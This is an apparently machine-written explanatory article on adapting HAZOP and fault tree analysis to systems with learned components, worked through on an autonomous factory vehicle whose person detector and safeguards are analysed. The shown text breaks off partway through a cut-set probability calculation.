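# Fault tree analysis and HAZOP for systems with AI components, and the interaction hazards they miss

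## The two methods and the systems they are now applied to

Fault tree analysis and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) are methods from the 1960s for working out how an engineered system could hurt someone before it does. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design part by part and asks what would happen if each part did something its designers didn't intend. In a fault tree analysis, an analyst picks one unwanted outcome, such as an explosion, and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. Engineers developed the methods for chemical plants, missile programmes and nuclear power stations. They now also try them on systems that contain neural networks, though neither method was designed for such systems.

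### A factory vehicle and some definitions

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), funded one such attempt. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) applied adapted versions of both methods to an autonomous guided vehicle (AGV), a small driverless flatbed that takes raw material to assigned machines in a manufacturing cell and carries the finished parts to the next station. Cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) feed a learned controller, which makes every steering and speed decision without a guide wire or magnetic track to follow. The shop floor changes constantly, and the AGV has to avoid people, other AGVs, pallets and moving equipment. Chambers adds more traditional protections around the controller: emergency stop buttons, a remote override for a human operator, reduced-speed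 zones and, in one scenario, laser scanners that force a stop without any AI.

Chambers counts the case study as practical evidence for the adapted methods. That seems generous. The worksheets are conceptual, they leave out hardware faults, and Chambers compares them with no record of what went wrong on real vehicles. They give a good picture of how the methods look on such a system, and very little idea of how many hazards the methods would catch. (The conclusions are also Chambers's own, and not HSE policy.)

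A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. An AGV driving at full speed towards a spot that its controller wrongly takes for open floor is in a hazardous state, whether or not anyone is standing there. An *accident* is an event in which harm occurs, such as the vehicle hitting someone. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's manual for fault tree analysis, uses the same distinction when it describes preliminary hazard analysis, an early survey of a design. The analyst first lists the hazardous elements, and then the events that could turn a hazardous condition into an accident.

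A *failure* occurs when a component no longer does what its specification requires, as when the AGV's brake seizes or a camera stops working. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish this from the broader term "fault". In their example, a drawbridge attendant gives the command to open at the wrong moment, and one leaf of the bridge flips up. The bridge has not failed, because it is meant to open on command, but the system is now in a state that nobody wanted, which they call a fault. A fault tree can include both, so the method is not limited to broken parts.

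A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. One example is the network that picks out people in the AGV's camera images. Its developers adjusted the network's internal numbers until its answers for a large set of labelled images matched the labels well enough.

An *interaction hazard* arises from how parts, people and surroundings act on one another, and it can occur even when every part meets its specification. Suppose, with invented figures, that the person detector must report someone within half a second of their coming into view, and the brakes must stop a loaded vehicle within one metre. At 1.5 metres per second, the AGV travels 0.75 metres before the report and another metre after it, 1.75 metres in all. A worker leaves a pallet in a permitted bay beside a corner, and a colleague steps out from behind it, 1.2 metres in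 front of the vehicle. The detector reports on time, the brakes perform as specified and the pallet is in a permitted place, but the AGV still hits the colleague. Somebody should have written a rule about sight lines at corners, but such a rule belongs to no single part, and nobody would think to write it without first noticing the hazard.

### Where the methods came from

HAZOP began at the British chemical company ICI, where "critical examination", a technique for questioning management decisions, was popular in the 1960s. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken Gee decided to apply it to the design of a new phenol plant. C&I's *Safety first* (2016) describes how a team of three met three days a week for four months to look for possible deviations in the process and their consequences. They found many hazards and operating problems that would otherwise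 have come as a surprise. Trevor Kletz, the ICI safety adviser who later made the method famous and is sometimes credited with inventing it, called this the first recognisable HAZOP. He said he was too busy running existing plants to take much interest at the time.

Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates the phenol study to 1964, while other accounts give 1963. The fully developed method had its trial run on a boiler plant in 1968. In the few years before that, one new ICI plant had taken about three years to reach full capacity, and the company had abandoned another within six months of starting it up. The first published guide followed in 1977. Crawley recalls that HAZOP was originally meant for examining large continuous plants in their steady state. Each flow, temperature and pressure in such a plant has a value it should hold, so a departure is easy to name, whereas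 an AGV on a busy shop floor has no such steady state.

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962, under a US Air Force contract to study the launch control system of the Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile. Boeing then extended the method to the rest of the missile system and, from about 1966, to civil aircraft. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that early in the Apollo programme someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and that the unacceptably low result led NASA to avoid quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was using fault trees by 1975. Interest grew after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the commission published its own handbook on the method in 1981.

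### Where each analysis starts

A HAZOP starts from a deviation. The team states the *design intent* of one part of the system (what the part is supposed to do) and uses short prompts called guide words, such as "no" or "late", to imagine departures from it. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes the aim as stimulating the participants' imagination in a systematic way. For example, if the deviation is "late detection of a person" on the AGV, the team asks what could cause it, such as poor light or an overloaded processor. It then asks what would follow. The AGV would brake late, which could lead to a collision, but also to a sudden stop that throws a load of machined parts onto the floor. Because the team works from the deviation back to its causes and forward to its consequences, nobody has to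 know beforehand which bad outcome it could lead to.

A fault tree starts with an outcome, the *top event*, such as "AGV hits a person". The analyst then identifies its immediate causes. In this example, the vehicle was moving towards the person, *and* it did not stop in time. It did not stop in time because the controller gave no timely command to stop, *or* because the brakes did not respond to one. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way until reaching causes that need no further breakdown, the *basic events*. The finished tree combines these events with ands and ors, and the analyst can use it to derive the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event.

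An analyst must therefore name the top event before drawing a fault tree, and the tree contains only what contributes to that event. Even a flawless tree for "AGV hits a person" will contain nothing about an AGV that stops across a fire exit without touching anyone. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that a fault tree is not a model of all possible system failures, and that even for its own top event it includes only the faults the analyst judges realistic. They add that analysts define the top event wrongly "a surprising number of times", which makes the rest of the analysis wrong too.

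How much this matters depends on the system. For the Minuteman, three trees were enough by their account: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of the motor and one for what they call a fault launch. The worst outcomes for a missile or an AGV are fairly obvious. For a newer kind of machine, or an old one in new surroundings, analysts need a way to identify the outcomes, and a HAZOP is one option. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend combining backward analysis with forward methods, which start from a cause and trace its effects. Backward analysis stays focused on the outcome that matters, and adding forward methods helps to make the analysis broad enough.

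### What a learned component changes

Chambers argues that the traditional methods were designed for conventional, deterministic systems and so fail to capture risks specific to AI, though he thinks engineers can adapt them. "Deterministic" is probably not the best word for the difficulty, because fault trees have used probabilities since their early days, and a trained network usually returns the same answer for the same image.

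Both methods depend on a description of what each part should do. With hand-written software, a reviewer can go through the program line by line and ask what each line is for. The AGV's person detector has a stated intent, something like "detect people in the vehicle's path", but it consists of a very large set of fitted numbers, none of which has a stated purpose that a HAZOP team could look up. The training images partly specify what the detector should do, but nobody can read them as a specification. A team can still write down "no detection" as a deviation, but it will struggle to fill in the column for causes. The fault tree analyst has the same difficulty. In Chambers's tree for a collision, one of the boxes at which the analysis stops is labelled "algorithmic blind spots". That label is fair, but it is much less informative than "brake line ruptured" because it doesn't specify which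 people the vehicle will miss, or in which circumstances.

A learned component can also err when nothing is broken. In one row of Chambers's HAZOP worksheet, the AGV mistakes a reflective floor for open space, and the listed causes are glare and sensor calibration drift. Calibration drift is a familiar fault that a technician can measure and correct, but glare can produce a wrong answer even when the camera is working properly and the network's calculation is unchanged. In another row, the AGV is poor at detecting dark-coloured objects because the training data had too little variety. Repair would not help there, since the component is in the same condition as when it was installed.

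Fault trees also suit these errors badly because the errors come in degrees, while an event in a fault tree either happens or does not. Stamatelatos and colleagues concede that even a valve that opens partway is hard to model for this reason. A detector can report a person slightly late, slightly to the left of where they are, or with middling confidence. Whether any of this is dangerous depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses the report.

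Finally, a learned component's surroundings affect how often it makes errors, as well as how much those errors matter. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate the second effect with broken windscreen wipers, which are a minor annoyance in clear weather and much more serious in heavy rain. To illustrate the first, a hypothetical detector might miss one person in 10,000 under ordinary factory lighting and one in 50 when low sun comes through the loading door. Such a detector has no single error rate comparable to a fuse's rating. The rate changes if the AGV moves to a building with more windows, even though the component is identical. It can also change in the same building if the factory brings in new packaging or work clothes that the training data did not include. Engineers call this kind of change concept drift, and Chambers warns that reassessing the risks at intervals, or after some trigger,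 can miss it.

The road-vehicle industry calls much of this *functional insufficiency*. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the "safety of the intended functionality", distinguishes two forms. A specification is insufficient if it omits a necessary requirement, such as that the vehicle recognise a crouching person. If the requirement is specified but the technology cannot meet it in some conditions, such as low sun, the performance is insufficient. In either case, a triggering condition in the surroundings, such as the sun or the crouching person, exposes the weakness and contributes to hazardous behaviour. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems.

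Functional insufficiencies and interaction hazards overlap but are different. A detector that fails to register dark clothing has an insufficiency by itself, while the collision at the corner depended on the detector, the brakes, the pallet and the colleague together. Someone applying ISO 21448 could correctly classify that collision as insufficient specification of the whole vehicle, but this only labels the gap afterwards and doesn't explain how anyone would have found it beforehand.

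### The standards in force

The main international standards for the two methods explain how to use them but do not oblige anyone to do so. The HAZOP standard is IEC 61882, whose second edition dates from March 2016 and which IEC lists as stable until 2028. Its guidance is to confirm, before starting, that HAZOP is the most appropriate technique for the task. The fault tree standard is IEC 61025, and its current edition is still the second, IEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2006). A draft of the third edition, BSI's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2026), came out in the UK on 31 July 2026, after European standardisers had dropped an earlier attempt, CENELEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2023). Obligations come from other sources, such as the US rule on process safety in chemical plants, which requires a hazard analysis and lists both methods among the acceptable ones. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI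 in road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which has less standing than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and has a clause on the safety analysis of AI systems. A factory AGV falls outside the scope of all three documents.

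## How a HAZOP is carried out on a learned component

A HAZOP is mostly a series of meetings. The team divides the design into nodes (parts, or flows between parts, that it can examine one at a time), states the design intent of each node and applies the guide words to the node's properties. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action needed. A team can still follow these steps when one of the nodes is a neural network, but each step is harder for different reasons.

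### The team

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI wanted a formal technique because the quality of its earlier design reviews depended too heavily on who was in the study team. A HAZOP team has a facilitator, who leads the discussion, and a scribe, who keeps the worksheet. The other members should know from experience how the system runs and is maintained. For the AGV, they might be a brake engineer, a control engineer, a maintenance technician, a shop-floor worker, and the person who chose and labelled the detector's training images. That last person may be unavailable if the factory bought the detector from a supplier.

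Crawley thinks the facilitator matters more to the result than the training of the other members. A good facilitator doesn't supply answers, even to a familiar problem, because the team would lose heart. They ask about a raised eyebrow and stop when the team tires, which can happen within five minutes. Crawley complains about facilitators who recite "no flow" by rote, and would rather they asked what would happen if a particular pump tripped. On the AGV, "What will the vehicle do on a December afternoon, when the loading door opens and the sun hits the wet floor?" is more likely to start an argument than "misinterpretation of sensor input", which will probably get nods.

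So the procedure has reduced the dependence on individuals without removing it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP for software, to a robot that assists with breast screening, and it acknowledges that the results depend on how creatively the analysts use the guide words. (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, explore whether a language model can support the early stages.)

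### Dividing the system into nodes

In a chemical plant, the nodes are typically lengths of pipe and the vessels they connect. The flows in the AGV are images from the camera to the detector, reports of people from the detector to the path planner, and speed commands to the motors. These make reasonable nodes because engineers can state what each flow is for. The team may also want to divide the work by time. Crawley points out that a batch process needs a separate analysis of each step, with its own guide words. An AGV's delivery round is much like a batch, so pulling away from a machine and turning into an aisle could each be a node.

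HAZOP guide words are harder to apply inside the detector. A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Training adjusts all the layers together, and nobody specifies what any one layer should contribute. An engineer could double every number that leaves one layer, halve the weights by which the next layer multiplies them, and get a detector that behaves exactly as before. So the guide word "more", which describes a deviation when applied to flow in a pipe, may not describe one when applied to the numbers inside a network.

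Treating the whole detector as a single box can hide faults in its design. Crawley describes a HAZOP of a refrigeration plant that missed a badly specified drain valve. The valve's closing spring was much stronger than the pressure available to open it, so no oil could drain. The symbol on the drawing did not show what style of valve it was, and a box labelled "person detection" leaves out much more about the detector.

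Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, made an early proposal for dealing with this, which they call HILLS. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock with its camera and steers into it. They run a separate HAZOP at each of three levels:

- At the *system level*, the nodes are the user, the hardware and the transmission of data.
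- At the *machine-learning lifecycle level*, most of the nodes are steps in the making of the model: collecting data, labelling it, preprocessing it, choosing hyperparameters (settings that developers pick before training) and deploying the result. Localisation, the estimate of position, also appears here.
- At the *inner level*, the nodes are parts of the network. If it has up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger network, the analysts group the layers into blocks such as "feature extracting" and "object detection".

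The lifecycle level is the best idea in HILLS. People carry out most of the lifecycle steps, and each step has a purpose that a team can write down, such as "label every person in every image". The team can then ask how and why someone might fail to do it. A team studying the AGV would need this level to trace the vehicle's poor detection of dark objects to the training data.

The inner level seems much weaker. Nothing in training keeps a block of layers named "feature extracting" to that job. One sample row has the deviation "imprecise extracting", the cause "less layers" and the mitigation "using deeper layers". This is general (and debatable) advice about building networks, and a team can't use it to tell whether its own network has too few layers. Qi and colleagues allow a team to skip the inner level if it has found and mitigated all the hazards at the levels above, but a team can't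 know that it has found them all.

### Stating the design intent

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) says HAZOP rests on the theory that dangerous events come from deviations from design or operating intentions. For a cooling pipe, the intent might be "deliver ten cubic metres of water an hour to the heat exchanger at 15 degrees", and the flow rate and temperature can each deviate from it. The intent "detect people in the vehicle's path" contains no quantities, and it isn't clear who counts. It could include someone crouching, a driver sitting on a forklift, an arm reaching out from behind a pallet, or a person's reflection in a glass door. The developers settled some of these cases when they labelled the training images, often without noticing that they were deciding anything. Suppose the labellers skipped anyone who was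 more than half hidden by machinery. A detector that ignores such people would match its labels, but a safety team that has read only "detect people" would call this a dangerous deviation.

One fix is to write the intent in much more detail, condition by condition. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) suggests giving test data attributes such as time of day and weather, and setting the desired performance separately for each condition. For the AGV, with invented figures, the intent might become: "Report the position of every person within five metres of the planned path, within half a second of their coming into view, in any posture, with the floor wet or dry and the loading door open or shut." A team can then apply guide words to the delay, the distance and each of the conditions.

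Misses make it hard to specify what a person detector should do. If the specification permits one miss in 10,000, a single miss is within specification, although it could kill someone. If it permits no misses, the detector will almost certainly fail it, and the team learns nothing from calling the detector deviant. The practical solution is probably to write two separate statements. The HAZOP uses the intent that the detector reports every person, so that the team discusses every kind of miss, and the acceptance tests use the permitted miss rate.

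A team can also use the HAZOP to improve the statement of intent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests using HAZOP to find how a learned component could contribute to a hazardous event. The developers then use the findings to revise the requirements, for example by widening the range of objects in the training data or changing the penalties for certain actions during training. This is a little circular, since the HAZOP needs a statement of intent before it can start, but a rough version is enough for the first pass.

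In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) compare the system with what its users expect instead of with its design intent. They tried this with a group of five people on Ari, an assistive robot. The group ran out of time before finishing the guide words, but it identified problems missing from the usual lists, such as the erosion of a user's confidence. Menon and Rainer are interested in ethical hazards, but the same change would be useful on a shop floor. A worker who has seen the AGV stop for her fifty times may walk in front of it because she expects it to stop again. A team can discuss the deviation "stops less readily than the worker expects" without knowing anything about how the network works internally.

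### Choosing the guide words

*Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) concluded that HAZOP seems not to apply to vehicles without modification, because the standard contains no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. For the output of a learned component, that looks too pessimistic. The classic words work quite well on the AGV's reports of people, as these invented deviations illustrate:

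| Guide word | Deviation in the report | What the AGV might do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No report of a person in the path | Drive on |
| Late | The report arrives a second late | Brake too late |
| More | Reports of people who aren't there | Stop so often that staff start to override it |
| Part of | Position, but no direction of movement | Plan a path across the person's route |
| Other than | A report of a pallet where a person stands | Pass too close to something that can move |
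| Reverse | Someone approaching appears as someone leaving | Speed up |

The classic guide words work much less well on training data. "Reverse labelling" means very little, and "more data" is usually an improvement. Qi and colleagues therefore redefine three of the words for the lifecycle level and add five new ones. "Less" and "more" now refer to the amount of data, and "part of" to an incomplete definition or setting. Among the new words, "wrong" means a wrong setting or value, "invalid" a value or flow that may conflict with other components, and "incomplete" a value with something missing. "Perturbed" means that an outside attacker has altered the data, and "incapable" that nobody can label part of it. On the AGV, "incapable" would cover an image so dark that a labeller can't tell a person from a coat on a hook. "Wrong" and "incomplete" overlap heavily with "other than" and "part of",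 so probably only "perturbed" and "incapable" add something new.

Chambers's 2025 worksheet for the HSE uses a different kind of guide word, namely "misinterpretation", "bias amplification", "overconfidence", "drift" and "generalisation failure". A word like "late" is neutral and applies to dozens of properties, whereas "drift" names a known machine-learning problem, so a team that uses it has named a cause before the discussion starts. In the rows Chambers shows, each word is paired with a single property, and much of the row restates the word's meaning. For "drift", the deviation is that the AGV's performance degrades over time, and one of the causes is "concept drift".

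This is, in effect, a checklist. It has some value for mechanical engineers who have never heard of these problems, and Chambers wants the approach to suit traditional engineers working alongside AI specialists. But a checklist mostly reminds people of known problems, and guide words are supposed to help a team find new ones.

Other recent work moves HAZOP further from physical machinery. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists it among the strategies for managing risk in systems built on large language models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises for the people who take safety decisions about the most capable AI systems. In one, the decision-maker has 90 minutes to find unrecorded objections without automated assistance, using the guide words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if".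 "Assumed" would be a good addition for the AGV, because a path planner might treat the absence of a report as proof that nobody is there.

### Filling in a row

Chambers's row about the reflective floor fills every column of the worksheet. The node is the AGV's navigation system, the property is "sensor input" and the guide word is "misinterpretation". Together they give the deviation already described, in which the system mistakes a reflective floor for open space. Its causes are glare and calibration drift. The consequences are a collision with fixed structures or people, and a production line stoppage. Chambers lists a human operator's remote override and emergency stop buttons as existing safeguards. The recommended actions are to validate sensor data in real time and to test the vehicle more thoroughly in all its likely environments.

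The row is missing the condition that makes this reading dangerous. A floor normally is open space, and the AGV is supposed to drive on it, so something else must be there for the reading to cause harm. The floor might mirror the ceiling lights, with the glare hiding the bottom of a pallet, or a wet patch might mirror an empty aisle, which the controller could mistake for more aisle. These mechanisms call for different tests, but "glare" could refer to either.

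The team also has to calculate whether the safeguards act in time. Suppose the AGV travels at 1.5 metres per second and stops within one metre once it brakes, as in the collision at the corner, and the remote operator takes two seconds to notice a problem and react. The vehicle covers three metres in that time and up to one more while it brakes, so the override may not protect anyone less than four metres ahead. An emergency stop button also depends on a person reacting in time, and that person has to be standing near it.

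The actions are vague too. Real-time validation can catch a dead camera or a blank image, but an image of a shiny floor may be valid. The phrase "all likely environments" doesn't specify which floor a test engineer should wet, or at what time of day.

### A catalogue of causes

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues performed a HAZOP on computer vision in general. They treated the algorithm as a black box and followed the information in a scene from the light source, through the air and off the objects, into the lens, the sensor and finally the software. This gave them seven locations with 52 parameters in total, such as the transparency of the air or the texture of an object. Applying 17 guide words to each parameter made 884 combinations, each covering a single deviation. The work produced 947 entries and, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, took nine computer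 vision experts a year.

Zendel and colleagues call these entries "visual hazards", meaning anything that causes a loss of information. They are conditions in which a vision system is likely to err, and whether an error could hurt anyone depends on what the system controls. The entries are far more specific than "glare". One describes a reflecting object that is closer than expected, so its reflections look larger than they should, and gives the result as "mirrored scene taken for real". This is one plausible explanation of the AGV's trouble with the floor, and a team could have found it among these entries.

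They also checked whether the entries correspond to real errors, which is rare in this literature. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. They searched three popular test datasets for these entries, and the best-covered dataset contained only 76. Then they outlined the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. The error rates inside the outlines were between 1.05 and 2.23 times those for the whole images, depending on the algorithm and the dataset. Error rates in randomly placed patches of similar size were about the same as for the whole image, so patch size doesn't explain the difference. The results for one dataset were erratic because much of its reference data was missing. All six algorithms were also hand-written, and a neural network might make errors in different places. Still, this is decent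 evidence that experts working through guide words can identify conditions that cause errors.

*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) is a similar study of lidar, the AGV's other sensor. It lists 136 entries for lidar, each linked to an entry for cameras, and reproduces several of them in a laboratory. A shiny plastic box returned only 70% as many points as a plain reference surface, with visible holes, and retro-reflectors facing the sensor returned 10%. The study used foils and cat's-eye reflectors with a single low-cost lidar. High-visibility jackets also carry retro-reflective strips, so a factory might want to try the experiment with a jacket. The study also examined 639 road images that an automatic detector had flagged for airborne particles such as spray and fog. The lidar data was also degraded in 426 of these cases, severely in 181. If the AGV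 team writes "lidar" in the safeguards column for a camera error, it should check that the condition causing the error doesn't also impair the lidar.

The catalogue can also guide testing. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends using it to judge how thorough a set of test data is. It adds that developers who test with artificial images must show that the results hold for real ones. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* warns of a combinatorial explosion when testers try to cover everything systematically, so a team will have to choose what to test.

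### Connecting training errors to accidents

A catalogue of scenes can't help with causes in the training process. For those, HILLS needs a connection between its levels, because a labelling mistake hurts nobody by itself. For this reason, Qi and colleagues call the deviations they find below the system level "latent hazards". They propose two ways to work out which dangerous behaviour each could lead to.

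The simpler method is to match guide words. If the system level has "no action" and the lifecycle level has "no localisation", the shared "no" is a reason to consider whether one causes the other. That is sensible here, because a vehicle that has lost its position may well do nothing. But the same rule would pair "wrong label" at the lifecycle level with "wrong value" at the system level, where the listed hazard is loss of communication, which has no obvious connection with mislabelled pictures. The rule would also miss that a wrong label could easily lead to "no detection". Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of guide words is quite subjective and that their matching handles only the ideal case of identical words, but these examples suggest that even identical words don't help very much.

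Their other proposal is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable that depends on others. Take an invented example from the AGV. A team believes there is a 20% chance that the labelling of crouching people was poor. It guesses that the detector will miss a crouching dummy in 30% of test runs if the labelling was poor, and in 5% if it was good. The overall chance of a miss is then

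0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

The calculation also works backwards. If the detector misses the dummy on a run, the probability that the labelling was poor rises from 20% to 60% (0.06 / 0.10). This would be useful for deciding where to look after a failed test, provided that the three starting numbers are meaningful.

The network fragment published in HILLS covers only some security threats at the two lower levels, and its probabilities are illustrative. Qi and colleagues suggest setting the probability of a threat to 100%, which makes the result conditional on an attack taking place. They leave out the system level because its concepts are too abstract to turn into variables easily, although that is the level at which the vehicle's collisions occur. They describe using such networks in practice as an open challenge.

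A simpler method is to have someone write the connection as a sentence: "The labellers skipped people who were crouching, so the detector doesn't report them, so the AGV doesn't slow down for someone picking up a dropped part." If nobody can finish the sentence, the row may not matter for safety. A finished sentence is also close to what an analyst needs for a branch of a fault tree.

### What a useful row contains

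Many of the rows in these studies fail that test. Qi and colleagues give fourteen sample rows for the lifecycle level, including "low prediction accuracy", "inappropriate hyperparameter" and "data washing incomplete". None of them mentions an object that the vehicle could hit or a condition of the water. The sample rows for the inside of the network are similar. One lists as its latent hazard the "dying ReLU problem", a textbook fault in which parts of a network stop responding during training. Developers already know about these problems and would try to avoid them in any product, whether or not it was dangerous.

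Chambers's rows are uneven. The ones about reflective floors and dark objects describe conditions a person could find in the factory. The row for "generalisation failure" has the AGV responding inappropriately to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles. It lists deadlocks and manual intervention as consequences but omits collision, which is the obvious worry.

The best rows in HILLS are at the system level, because they describe hazards that a reader can picture and an engineer can address. For example, if the underwater vehicle takes no action, the current makes it hard to hold a stable course, and it may move into an unsafe area. One cause is a momentary loss of camera data, and a second guidance system that uses sound would help.

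What makes the difference is the situation. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* recommends finding deviations in a vehicle's behaviour first and then analysing each in the relevant operating scenarios, to see which could become hazards. A useful row for a learned component should therefore name a place and its conditions, describe what the vehicle does next and who is in the way, and explain why the safeguards would or wouldn't act in time. It should end with a test that the vehicle can fail. With invented details, the row about the floor might become:

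| Column | Chambers | A fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Navigation system | Reports of people, from detector to path planner |
| Property and guide word | Sensor input, "misinterpretation" | Presence of a report, "no" |
| Deviation | Reflective floor taken for open space | No report of a person crouching beside a pallet at the loading door |
| Causes | Glare; calibration drift | Wet floor mirrors the bright doorway; few training images show anyone crouching on a wet floor |
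| Consequences | Collision with structures or people; line stoppage | AGV continues at 1.5 metres per second and hits the person |
| Safeguards | Remote override; emergency stop buttons | Laser scanner, if it works at that height over a wet floor; override too slow within four metres |
| Actions | Validate sensor data; test robustness | Drive past a crouching dummy with the floor wet and the door open; crawl speed at the door until the AGV passes; one named engineer responsible |

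Rows like this take longer to write. Each covers a narrow situation, so the team needs a way to choose which situations to cover, and it will overlook some.

The number of hazards that a HAZOP on a learned component would miss is unknown. HILLS aims to cover all potential hazards, but Qi and colleagues did not measure how many it missed on the underwater vehicle, and Chambers did not measure this for the AGV. Menon and Rainer report that participants thought they would have missed a number of their hazards without the guide words. This is encouraging, but it is the participants' opinion, and the study had no comparison group.

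Measuring how many hazards a HAZOP misses would be awkward but possible. The 2026 proposal on frontier AI decisions includes an exercise in which someone plants two or three substantive errors in a plausible analysis, and the decision-maker must find them without being told how many there are. An experimenter could test a HAZOP team the same way by hiding known hazards in a design, or a factory could keep the worksheet and check every later near miss against it. CV-HAZOP tested whether the conditions on its list produce errors, and the reverse test would start from errors and count how many match no entry on the list.

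## How a fault tree is built around a learned component

A HAZOP worksheet deals with one deviation per row, but a collision often requires two or three deviations together. If the AGV has a laser scanner that can stop it without any AI, the AI's failure to detect a person does no harm unless the scanner stop fails in the same encounter. A fault tree shows such combinations. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) sets out the rules for drawing one, and the later NASA manual keeps most of them.

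### Drawing the tree

The analyst first writes the top event as a fault, stating what happens and when. For example, "The moving AGV hits a person standing in its path, in a single encounter" is specific enough to have definite causes, whereas "AGV accident" is too vague. If the statement doesn't fit in its box on the diagram, Stamatelatos and colleagues advise drawing a bigger box. The analyst also records the tree's assumptions, which in this example are that the person is already in the path, the vehicle is moving and its brakes work.

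The analyst next identifies the event's causes, which should be immediate, necessary and sufficient. Immediate causes are only one step back from the event. They are necessary and sufficient if, taken together, they always produce the event and nothing else does. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a tap with no water coming out. The immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it, and the analyst then traces the lack of water back along the pipe. An analyst who began with the water company shutting off the supply would have left out the blocked tap.

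The ANDs and ORs that join the causes to the event are called gates. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) uses both in a small example about a lock that helps migrating fish. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails OR the alert fails, and the alert fails only if the public AND the operator fail to act. So there are two minimal cut sets, one containing only the electricity failure and the other containing the two human omissions.

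OR gates are easy to misuse. Vesely and colleagues point out that the events below an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above it. "Valve closed through human error", for example, is one way for a valve to be closed. If an event below an OR gate only sometimes leads to the event above, an AND gate is probably missing. Analysts could easily make this mistake with a learned component by putting "low sun" directly under "detector misses person". The detector finds most people even in low sun, so something else has to combine with the sun to produce a miss.

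For the AGV, the immediate causes of the collision are that the controller gives no timely command to stop, AND that the laser-scanner stop fails. The controller may give no command because its path planner never received a report of the person, OR because the planner received one and then dropped the track (its running record of where the person is). The tree then looks like this:

- AGV hits the person (AND)
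  - Controller gives no timely command to stop (OR)
    - Detector misses the person
    - Planner drops the track
  - Laser-scanner stop fails

The scanner appears here because of the handbooks' "No Miracles" rule. An analyst may not assume that a lucky breakdown, such as a flat battery, will stop the AGV just before impact. But if a part working normally would interrupt the sequence, as the scanner would, the tree must include a fault that prevents it from doing so.

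### Parts that work on a wrong signal

As a check that nothing is missing, the handbooks sort the faults of a component into three kinds:

- A *primary fault* occurs in conditions that the component should withstand, as when a tank with a bad weld bursts below its rated pressure.
- A *secondary fault* occurs in conditions beyond those, as when the tank bursts above its rated pressure.
- A *command fault* occurs when the component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, usually because it received a wrong signal or none.

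When the detector misses someone, the planner has a command fault. It computes a valid path for its input, which shows the floor as empty. The motors also have a command fault, because they correctly drive the vehicle along that path. Testing the planner or the motors would reveal no defect in either. The analyst has to trace the signal upstream to a part that turned a good input into a bad output, which here is the detector.

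Correct messages can also cause a fault if they arrive in the wrong order. Vesely and colleagues describe how three successive messages from General Beauregard arrived out of order during the American Civil War, with a bad effect on the battle. An AGV's planner could likewise receive position reports out of order and steer around where a person was standing a second earlier.

Primary and secondary faults are harder to separate in a detector than in a tank. A tank has a rated pressure, and a gauge shows whether the pressure exceeded it. A detector has an operational design domain, which describes the conditions it is meant for. A description such as "factory floor, indoor lighting" leaves unclear whether sunlight through an open loading door is included. A miss in that sunlight has the same place in the tree either way. But if the domain includes the sunlight, the miss is a primary fault,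 and the developers should improve the detector. If not, it is a secondary fault, and the factory should have kept the door shut.

### The cut sets

Let M stand for "detector misses the person", D for "planner drops the track" and S for "laser-scanner stop fails". The tree is then

(M OR D) AND S,

which multiplies out to

(M AND S) OR (D AND S).

The minimal cut sets are therefore {miss, scanner fails} and {drop, scanner fails}.

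*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) divides the arithmetic into three levels: the basic events, the cut sets and the top event. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in one encounter the probability of a miss is 0.01, that of a dropped track is 0.001 and that of a scanner failure is 0.001. The cut sets then have these probabilities:

- {miss, scanner fails}: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001
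- {drop, scanner fails}: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

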